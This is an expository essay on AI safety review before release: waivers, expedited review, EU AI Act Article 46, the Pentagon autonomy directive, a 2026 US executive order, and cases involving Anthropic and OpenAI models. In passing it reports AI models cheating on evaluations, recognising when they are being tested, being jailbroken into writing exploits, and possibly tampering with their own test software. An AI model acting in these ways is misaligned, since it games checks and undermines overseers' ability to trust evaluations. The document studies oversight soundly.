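# Preparing fast safety review so that AI emergencies do not require waivers

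## Release gates, waivers and expedited review

Before a powerful AI model goes into use, its developer tests it for danger, and sometimes a government body or an outside group does too. This safety review takes days or weeks, and a company can normally plan its launch around it. In an emergency, a government or developer may want to use the model before testing is finished, and the usual response is to waive the review. Supporters of preparing for fast review propose writing the tests, hiring the reviewers and rehearsing the procedure beforehand, so that a shortened review can replace the waiver. Similarly, the 100 Days Mission in medicine aims to have vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests ready within 100 days of the recognition of a pandemic threat.

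### What a release gate checks

A release gate is a check that an AI model must pass before anyone deploys or releases it. Many AI tests lead only to a published score. A test becomes part of a gate only when somebody has decided in advance which result would hold the model back, and has the authority to hold it back.

Gates for the most capable models usually start with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, break into a well-defended computer network, or work for days without supervision. Testers give the model tasks of known difficulty, often with tools such as a command line, and compare its results with a threshold or with the performance of human experts. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. This effort is called elicitation, and it uses better prompts, more tools,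 a larger computing budget or further training to get the model to show the most it can do.

A model with a dangerous capability may still be fit for release if its safeguards hold. These include refusals trained into the model, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring of users' accounts. Testers check these safeguards by acting as attackers and recording how much work it takes to get forbidden help.

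Testers examine the model's own behavior separately, because a model can do harm that no user asked for. They stage situations in which the model could deceive its operator, cheat on a task or bypass a restriction, and watch what it does. The weakness of these tests is that a model may recognize it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

The intended use determines which of these checks matters most. A model meant to defend computer networks has to be good at finding software flaws, so reviewers should expect capability tests to rate it as dangerous in this respect. They mainly need to establish whether such a capable model will behave safely once it has privileged access, and whether outsiders can use it for their own purposes.

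### Who does the checking, and on what authority

Developers do most of the safety review. They have the model first and know how they trained it, and their own written policies determine which results call for stronger safeguards or a delay. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are well-known examples. These gates are voluntary in that each company wrote its own rules and can change them.

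Two government bodies also test models. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and was renamed CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, during 2026. The department set it up to test models under voluntary agreements with their developers, not to license them. The next section covers what Executive Order 14409 means for that arrangement. The centre's independence is in some doubt, which matters because the White House could well be the party that wants a waiver in an emergency. In November 2026 PBS News carried an Associated Press story, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), that the White House had recently drawn the centre's officials into reporting informally to one of its offices. The other body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also works by agreement with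 the companies.

Outside evaluators include METR and Apollo Research. METR is a nonprofit that measures how long and complicated a task AI agents can finish unaided. Apollo Research specialises in deception and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not give it. Both depend on developers for early access to models. Neither can forbid a release, though a critical report may embarrass a company into postponing one.

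There is a lot of AI legislation, but little of it creates release gates. Some American states require developers to publish safety policies or report incidents, but these duties do not require anyone to approve a model before its release. The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find, but developers still do not need an official's permission to release a model.

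The Act's real release gate applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, policing or border control, and certain safety components of regulated products. Their providers must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters like risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. For most of the listed sensitive uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, biometric systems are currently the only ones on that list that involve outside assessors.

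Military release gates are a third kind, alongside statutory and voluntary ones. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons bind its own staff, but its leadership can change them.

### A deadline of ten days

Suppose a wave of cyberattacks is shutting down hospitals, ports and ministries in one country. A developer has just finished training a model that is far better than any released model at finding and fixing software flaws. The government wants to start using it to defend its networks within 10 working days, but ordinary review takes 25.

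A waiver is a decision to release a model without the safety check or before it is finished. A minister who tells the developer on day 2 to connect the model has granted one. So has a minister who lets the tests run their full 25 days but connects the model on day 10, because for the last 15 days the country's networks depend on a system that nobody has cleared.

An expedited review runs faster than usual, but it still performs a fixed minimum of checks and can still end in refusal. In the invented case, the testers might work in shifts, run the safeguard tests and the conduct tests at the same time, and report on day 9 that the government should leave the model unconnected. If the testers skip the conduct tests for lack of time, and those tests were part of the minimum, someone has waived them. If everybody involved knows that the model will be approved whatever the tests show, the review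 is a waiver, even if it produces a report.

Suppose the review reaches its deadline on day 10, and the testers ask for four more days because they have found entries in the model's logs that they cannot explain. The missed-deadline default is the rule for whether to release the model, hold it or extend the review. If the rule is release, the model goes into use without any official having to sign a waiver or answer for one. A hold keeps the model out of use until the testers finish, but puts strong pressure on the minister to grant a waiver. An extension gives the testers their four days, but it needs its own limit or it becomes a hold.

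### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

Some AI rules already include waiver clauses. One is Article 46 of the EU AI Act, *Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, which allows a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on the market, to authorise a specific high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete. The applicant must justify the request with exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of people's life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The authorisation is valid only in the authority's member state and for a limited period while the assessment continues, and the assessment must be finished without undue delay.

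Under the article's third paragraph, the authority may grant the authorisation only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and it must inform the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, the authorisation counts as justified, so here too a missed deadline favours release. The article gives no method for reaching a sound conclusion on compliance quickly, so the quality of this small review depends on what the authority has prepared beforehand.

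Police and civil protection authorities have a faster route. They may start using the system first and request authorisation during or after the use in urgent cases, either for exceptional reasons of public security or because of a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. If authorisation is refused, they must stop immediately and discard all results and outputs. This sanction is severe on paper, but it would be less effective in a case like network defence, where the output is rewritten software on a thousand servers and discarding it may reopen the security holes it fixed.

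The waiver in this article has applied since 2 August 2026, some 16 months before the earliest part of the gate it waives takes effect. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the article untouched but postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards, the national authorities and the frameworks for assessment were late. This bears directly on the case for preparation, since the gate was delayed for all systems in large part because the people who were to operate it were not ready.

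Article 46 also covers only specific high-risk systems, not general-purpose models as such. The Commission supervises large language models under a different chapter of the Act, and Article 46 becomes relevant only when someone builds such a model into a system for a high-risk use. Even then, it is unclear who would grant the derogation. The July 2026 amendments give the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but an authority acting for a single member state still grants derogations under Article 46.

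### The Pentagon's waiver for urgent military need

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing a 2012 version. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Unless exempt, such a weapon needs a senior review before formal development and again before fielding, and three of the department's highest officials must approve it each time. Before fielding, they verify, among other things, that the tests covered realistic conditions and possible enemy action, that operators can understand the weapon and switch its functions off, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that lawyers have finished their review.

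The directive's one-sentence waiver provision lets any of four senior officials ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need, set an end date for the waiver or require the review to be completed afterwards. It is looser than Article 46 in all these respects.

The waiver is tighter in another respect. It applies to the senior review and the list of things the three officials must verify, but the duties to test the weapon rigorously and review its legality also appear in other sections of the directive, which the waiver clause does not mention. Read literally, the directive lets an urgent weapon skip the senior review but still requires testing and legal review. A programme in a hurry might not respect that distinction.

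Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes. It is hard to establish how often the department has used it. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. The publication noted that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review, or that every such weapon had received a waiver. According to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice comes after the decision, so it cannot prevent a bad waiver, but it leaves a record that makes it easier to check whether waivers have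 been granted.

The directive also has two provisions that make some waivers unnecessary by settling the question of review before an emergency. The first exempts from senior review certain operator-supervised defences against sudden or saturation attacks, such as a ship's defences against incoming missiles. The second lets an earlier approval cover a later variant of the same weapon, unless changes to its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings take it outside what the officials approved. The second provision would be hard to apply to general-purpose AI models, since each new generation is a substantial change.

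Neither clause would apply to the hypothetical case. The US Department of Defense expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities from the directive. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its recitals also say that a component with a purely cybersecurity purpose is not a safety component, so a model that only defends networks would probably not have to pass the high-risk gate. The government with the 10-day deadline would be setting aside mostly voluntary checks, so it would not need a waiver clause. It may be able to do this with a telephone call to the developer, without justifying the decision to anyone or setting an expiry date.

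### The argument in four premises

The case for preparing fast review comes down to four claims:

1. Decision-makers waive gates because review is slow.
2. Preparation can make review much faster.
3. The faster review still finds what matters.
4. Those in charge will then use it instead of waiving.

An example with invented numbers shows how the case for a waiver depends on how long a review takes and how many flaws it catches. Suppose each working day without the model does the country one unit of harm, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a serious hidden flaw, which would do 400 units of harm inside the government's networks. The expected harm from skipping the review is then 20 units. An ordinary review that takes 25 working days and catches 90 per cent of such flaws prevents 18 of those units but adds 25 through delay, so a government that reasons this way grants the waiver.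 An expedited review that takes 10 working days and catches only 70 per cent prevents 14 units and adds 10, so it is better than a waiver even though it misses more flaws than the ordinary review. If it caught fewer than half, the waiver would again be the better choice.

The calculation assumes the first premise, because it counts delay as the only drawback of review. Real decisions can have other causes. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) includes a fictional scenario in which a developer's tests show that its new system has dangerous capabilities. The company uses the system internally anyway because it fears that a less cautious competitor would otherwise overtake it. The tests were done in time but did not change the decision. The scenario is not evidence of how often this happens, but it describes a kind of emergency that faster testing would not change.

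The same paper offers early support for the second premise. Its recommendations to the US government include formal plans for specific AI emergencies, with triggers that put them into effect, regular drills, and auditors embedded in AI companies. Wasil and colleagues had in mind emergencies in which AI is the threat: a system that escapes control, the theft of a powerful model, or help with biological weapons. In the network-defence case, the government wants to use AI quickly to respond to the emergency, so the plans would have to bind the government that wrote them. How much time preparation saves also depends on how the 25 days are spent. Contracts and security clearances can be arranged, and test software built, before there is a model to test, but preparation doesn't shorten an experiment that takes two weeks to run.

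A fair test of the third premise compares the expedited review with the ordinary review, not a perfect one. In the fictional scenario, the system can tell when it is being evaluated and the evaluators do not believe they could detect a lie, so fifteen more days of the same tests would not necessarily help them. Where extra time does help, for instance because testers need it to get the most out of an unfamiliar model, a shorter review will miss some of what the ordinary review would find, and somebody has to find out how much.

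The fourth premise concerns how officials behave, and it can fail even if the other three hold. The arithmetic assumed an official who gives a hidden flaw its full weight. But the damage from the attacks is on the news every evening, while the damage from a flawed model is uncertain, may come later and may become a successor's problem. An official who values the damage from a flaw at 150 units instead of 400 would calculate an expected damage of 7.5 units, and would waive a 10-day review even if it caught every flaw.

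## Is slow review the reason gates are waived?

If decision-makers waive gates because review is slow, people who reject a long review should accept a short one, and a government in a hurry with no fast review ready should let models through unchecked. American events in 2026 give some support to the first prediction. They fit the second less well, because in June 2026 officials with no procedure in place blocked one developer's models and held back another's.

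### When a review is worth the delay

The earlier comparison of delay with hidden flaws follows a simple rule. Reviewing pays when

p × d × L > c × T

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, d is the chance that the review finds it, L is the loss avoided if it does, c is the loss from each day's delay, and T is the number of days the review takes. The left side is the expected loss that the review prevents, and the right side is the loss from waiting for it.

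To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each day without the model costs $20 million, the chance of a serious flaw is 2 per cent, and finding the flaw would avoid a $30 billion loss.

| Review | Days (T) | Chance of finding the flaw (d) | Cost of delay | Expected loss avoided | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25 | 0.6 | $500m | $360m | Waive |
| Expedited | 8 | 0.45 | $160m | $270m | Review |
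| Expedited, with weak tests | 8 | 0.2 | $160m | $120m | Waive |

With these figures, p × L is $600 million, which is also the cost of a 30-day delay. A review is therefore worth running only if it takes fewer than 30 × d days, where d is the share of serious flaws it catches. The ordinary review would have to finish in under 18 days. An 8-day review would have to catch at least 27 per cent of serious flaws.

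The result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows before the review. If p is 3 per cent instead of 2, the ordinary 25-day review prevents an expected loss of $540 million and is worth its $500 million cost. An official who wants a waiver therefore only has to argue that the model is slightly safer than the testers fear. The rule also leaves out two complications. T should count only the days that review adds, because days the developer would have spent working on the model anyway cost nothing extra. And finding a flaw prevents the loss only if somebody repairs the model or keeps it out of use.

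Officials may waive even a review that passes this test, because they answer for c every day and perhaps never for L. An official who counts only a quarter of L sees an expected benefit of $67.5 million from the 8-day review, against a cost of $160 million, and would accept a review of about three days at most. An official who will be blamed for a disaster has the opposite bias, with reason to keep a model out of use for as long as possible, because the developer and its customers bear the cost of delay.

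### A window of 90, 30 or 14 days

The making of Executive Order 14409 is the clearest case in which the length of a review seems to have decided whether politicians would accept it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security holes in software, and gave it only to a small group of partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve then called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks about the model (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The White House drafted an order under which developers could show such models to the government before release. The draft allowed up to 90 days for this.

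President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to start, when some company executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the reasons that were public within the week. Trump said that he disliked certain aspects of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had called him that morning and reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, slow American developers down and let China overtake them.

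On 2 June Trump signed a revised order without a ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts and found that the notable changes were a shorter window, cut from 90 days to 30 when some industry officials had wanted 14, and the addition of the Secretary of Commerce to the chain of consultation. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, considered it otherwise practically the same document.

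The president refused to sign an order with a 90-day review, then 12 days later signed one with a 30-day review and few other changes. Even Frazier and Rozenshtein, who wanted the draft signed, thought the longer window was a burden, because a company taking part would ship later than a rival that did not. They also cited Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, who had noted that developers had recently released six models within three months. With 90-day windows, all six could have been under review at once. On the invented figures above, a 90-day delay would cost $1.8 billion, while even a perfect review would prevent an expected loss of only $600 million. A 14-day review would be worth its cost if it caught at least 47 per cent of serious flaws.

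Other factors could explain the president's change of mind. Trump never said publicly that the window was the part he disliked, and one source told reporters that he simply hated regulation. A shorter window also does not address the fear of licensing, which Cooksey noted had remained. Bessent's faction in the White House was pressing for a signature, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures aligned with Trump's movement had urged him to make testing mandatory. He might have signed even the 90-day version in June.

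The 30-day figure also seems to have come out of bargaining. There is no public estimate of how long the government's tests need or what evaluators would miss by stopping on day 30, so the negotiators cut T without knowing the effect on d. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, July 2026) lists a review too short to identify the risks among the order's possible gaps, along with criteria that cover too few models and developers that decline to take part.

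### What the order asks for

The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to produce two things with other agencies. One was a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The other was a voluntary framework under which developers could do the following:

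- ask the government whether a model they are developing qualifies;
- give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end at the release to trusted partners, and the public release may come later. The section ends by stating that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The White House also said on the day of the signing that it was not overseeing all new models.

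This process isn't a release gate. Section 3 doesn't specify any result that would hold a model back, or what happens if officials are still testing on day 30. The developer decides, so the default after a missed deadline is release. A developer in a hurry doesn't need a waiver, because it can decline to take part.

The order also encourages speed. Section 2 directs agencies to help local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This is close to the hypothetical case of a government that needs a new model to defend its networks. But the order contains no faster procedure for a model that defenders want before the 30 days end.

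The order did more to give CAISI a competitor than to promote it. It doesn't mention the centre's existing testing agreements with developers, and it lets the NSA decide which models matter. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has only a consulting role, through the Commerce Secretary. CAISI may still do much of the work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted reports that it would play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards.

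The agencies apparently met their deadline. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

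The White House showed the framework to more than ten companies on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it exempts models whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download. In the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) wrote in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that the threshold for covered models was secret, that only the companies at the meeting would learn the details, and that no single official was in charge. Those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may not have been final. Five Democratic senators had written to the White House before the meeting to ask what standards it used to assess models.

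By September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups was calling for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House still had not released the text. In late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the commitment as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. As long as the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it includes minimum checks, a rule for unfinished reviews or a faster track for emergencies.

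### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The first big test came seven weeks before the framework was due. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

Nobody had waived the testing of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company's own teams, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which is a way around the safeguards that unlocks a broad range of forbidden help. Anthropic said at launch that narrower jailbreaks probably existed,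 as they do for every model.

At 5.21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. Export controls normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. This one barred all foreign nationals, in the US or abroad, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

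The letter did not explain the concern in detail, and at first Anthropic got only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after the dispute, gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and issued the directive.

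Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the withdrawal prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic stood to gain from this result, but government testers could have repeated the comparison without much trouble.

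The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also raised more false alarms on ordinary programming work. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put their number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

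It is unclear how much of those 18 days was spent on testing. Anthropic said on the first evening that it had already confirmed that other public models could do what the report described. Training and checking the classifier took some of the time, and politics seems to have taken much of the rest. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but its results had little influence on what followed. The decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

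Under the first premise, we would expect an unprepared government to grant a waiver, but this one improvised a stop. The case is an imperfect test because no emergency gave the government a reason to want Fable 5 in use quickly. It does fit the point about who bears the consequences, since the officials who ordered the stop would have been blamed for a cyberattack with Fable 5, while the delay hurt Anthropic and its customers. Some of those customers were defenders, who lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

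On 26 May, 17 days before the directive, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without an orderly process the White House would respond to an AI cyber threat with whatever it could put together under pressure, and that this would lead to overreach. Their argument for preparing is broader than the argument about waivers, because it covers a panicked ban as well as a panicked release.

In June, nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before officials should act. That gap had little to do with speed, since the government had evaluators and they had tested the model. Anthropic has since started to draft a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's comparison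 is correct, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first criterion. With such a scale in place, officials might have settled the matter over a weekend.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was next. It is a family of three models, and Sol is the most capable. Four private testing organisations got access on 3 June and spent more than a month trying to break its safeguards. OpenAI had been showing the government the model's abilities since before the Anthropic shutdown, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The White House's cyber and science policy offices asked the company to limit the launch. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

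On 26 June OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, all approved by the government (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Altman told employees that officials were approving access customer by customer (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI said it had phased the launch at the government's request because the framework in the executive order did not exist yet (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026).

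CAISI then did additional testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On the evening of 7 July the company announced a full launch, and the models became public on 9 July. A source in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* said the administration had approved the launch. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". CAISI may have had more influence here than in the Anthropic case, though Transformer describes its role in both cases as peripheral.

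The tests before the launch were extensive, and not all of the results were reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 GPU hours. The best attack got the protected model to solve 10 per cent of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, but none after OpenAI added further safeguards. Among the outside evaluators, Apollo Research found no evidence that the risk of catastrophic scheming was substantially higher than with earlier models, and METR could not robustly measure how long a task Sol could complete because the model cheated so often.

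The most worrying result came from AISI's tests of the safeguards. OpenAI made repairs after each round, but in every round so far AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often developing one in only hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. OpenAI released the model after working to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, even though AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

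Within a month, the government pulled one model off the market over a narrow bypass, while another became public after evaluators had repeatedly found broad ones. The cases differ in that Fable 5 was already in use when the Amazon report reached the government, whereas OpenAI had time to respond to AISI's findings before its launch. It is also unknown whether the American officials gave AISI's results any weight. Still, neither the severity of the findings nor the speed of the tests explains the decisions very well, since AISI's tests quickly found serious problems.

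The GPT-5.6 preview, for which OpenAI waited 13 days, is some evidence that a short delay is easier to accept. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of government access process as a long-term default but called the preview the strongest path to broader availability within weeks. However, OpenAI had just seen the government shut down its main rival's best models, so it might have accepted a longer wait too. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that companies cannot really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in a model.

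### Delay, fear of the verdict and indifference

People have at least three motives for bypassing a review, and they respond differently to a faster one.

Some object only to the delay. They think the tests are useful but not worth the wait, as in the 25-day row of the table. The industry officials who wanted a 14-day window may be among them, since they asked for a shorter review rather than no review. Preparation can win these people over. They should also have no objection to a review that adds no days, for instance because it runs alongside the developer's own testing.

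Others waive the gate because they fear what the review will find. A company close to a launch may expect the testers to discover a problem that would force a delay, and a minister who has promised a new defence by Monday may not want a written warning against it. Suppose an official counts only $7.5 billion of the $30 billion loss but would find a refusal as painful as losing $10 billion. Each flaw the review finds then leaves the official $2.5 billion worse off by that count, even if the review takes no time. Better tests find more flaws, so they strengthen the motive to avoid review.

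Developers can have honest reasons for this fear. When Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, and he named Anthropic. The Commerce Department issued its directive against Anthropic ten days later. A developer that expects an unfair verdict needs published criteria and a way to appeal, which speeding up the same process would not provide. Officials may also fear some verdicts. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Unpublished warnings are easier to overrule, though the administration may have had other reasons, such as keeping security holes secret.

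An indifferent official will make the same decision whatever the testers find. In terms of the rule, L is zero because nobody will act on a finding, so even one day of delay is too long. Such an official doesn't always need a waiver and may let the review run, then ignore the results. Transformer describes CAISI's tests of Anthropic's model in roughly this way, and the fictional company in the scenario by Wasil and colleagues does the same.

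To outsiders, indifference to a risk can look the same as a considered decision to accept it. OpenAI gave reasons for releasing GPT-5.6 despite AISI's findings: a serious cyberattack takes many steps, OpenAI had placed safeguards throughout those steps, and it would keep testing and making repairs after the launch. These may be good reasons, but that would be easier to judge if OpenAI and AISI had published beforehand which result would postpone the release.

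Motives also mix, and people don't always give the real one. The reported objections to the May draft included both the time review would take and the risk that it would turn into licensing. Delay is the most respectable of the three complaints, so people who fear a verdict or don't care about it also have reason to cite delay, and the public record probably overstates how much slowness matters. A fast review would at least make delay harder to use as a pretext, because an official who turned down a review that added no days would have to give some other reason.

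## Where the time in an AI safety review goes

A review starts with an agreement on access, continues through testing and analysis, and ends with a decision. Evaluators can settle contracts and prepare test software in advance. Extra staff or computing power can speed up parts of the rest, but some steps have a minimum time that neither can reduce.

### Access, software and automated runs

First, the developer and the evaluators agree on what the evaluators may do with the model, who may see the results, and how both sides will protect their secrets. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received two versions of the model, its raw reasoning text, a guide to running it as a coding agent, and answers to a questionnaire about risks. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report before publication. According to AISI's *Early lessons from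 evaluating frontier AI systems*, evaluators also need a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, a way to switch safeguards off, and the ability to train the model further.

Lawyers and security staff can settle nearly all of this before the model exists. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends common standards, which leave less to negotiate, and a liaison at each company to coordinate the evaluation. The only tasks left on the day are opening the accounts and checking that they work, which should take hours. More computing power would not speed up this step. But an advance agreement covers only the companies that signed it, so a model from a new company would still need the full negotiation.

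The evaluators then connect the model to software that gives it tasks and tools, records what it does and scores the result. Here too, work done in advance saves the most time. AISI designs and reviews its experiments and drafts the report before it connects the model. It has to leave only the final prompts and settings until afterward.

Unfinished software can compromise a review as well as delay it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic admitted that it had used the model extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluation, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic thought the risk was small for this model, but noted that a model with bad intentions could use such work to tamper with the tests, and that hurried staff may accept code they don't fully understand. A team that finished its software beforehand would have less need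 for help from the model under test.

Automated runs come next, and computing power helps most with these. The tasks are independent, so a hundred machines can attempt a hundred of them at once, but the whole set takes at least as long as the longest single attempt. The GPT-5 system card from OpenAI includes a test in which an agent has 24 hours to work on a machine-learning competition, and up to 100 hours in some experiments. Ten times as many machines would get through more competitions in a day, but each attempt would still take 24 hours.

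AISI estimated that its lightest automated tests take a few days, but that the whole process, including quality checks and reporting, takes one to two weeks. Faster machines would not shorten those checks much.

### What a small computing budget hides

A tester could finish in less than the minimum time by stopping the longest attempts early. Many evaluations already limit attempts, usually with a cap on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In July 2026 AISI reported how much such a limit can distort a result.

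AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's cyber ability by its 80 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled human, that the model completes four times out of five. The best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI also has a simulated network attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

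The tokens a model needs for a task grow roughly in step with the time a human would need, so a token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, including those that matter most to a reviewer worried about serious attacks. Newer models also make better use of large numbers of tokens, so a cap that was good enough for last year's model may hide more of what this year's can do.

Extra machines only partly solve this. They can run many short attempts at once, which raises the chance that one succeeds, but a task that needs one long chain of steps needs one long attempt. If a model gets through 2.5 million tokens an hour, a figure chosen only for illustration, the small budget takes an hour and the large one takes 20 hours. A review with a day for automated runs has time for only one run at the large budget. If the testers find a mistake in their setup the next morning, repeating the run takes another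 day.

Money is a weaker reason to economise. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of 80 tasks would cost about $8,000, whereas each day of delay cost $20 million in the previous section's invented example.

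A small token budget can also change the conclusion. In an example from AISI, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. Success rates in AISI's tests rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the budget, which in the example works out to a little over 5 percentage points. If this pattern were dependable, testers could run short attempts and calculate the results of longer ones. AISI is working on such forecasts but still considers their reliability an open question.

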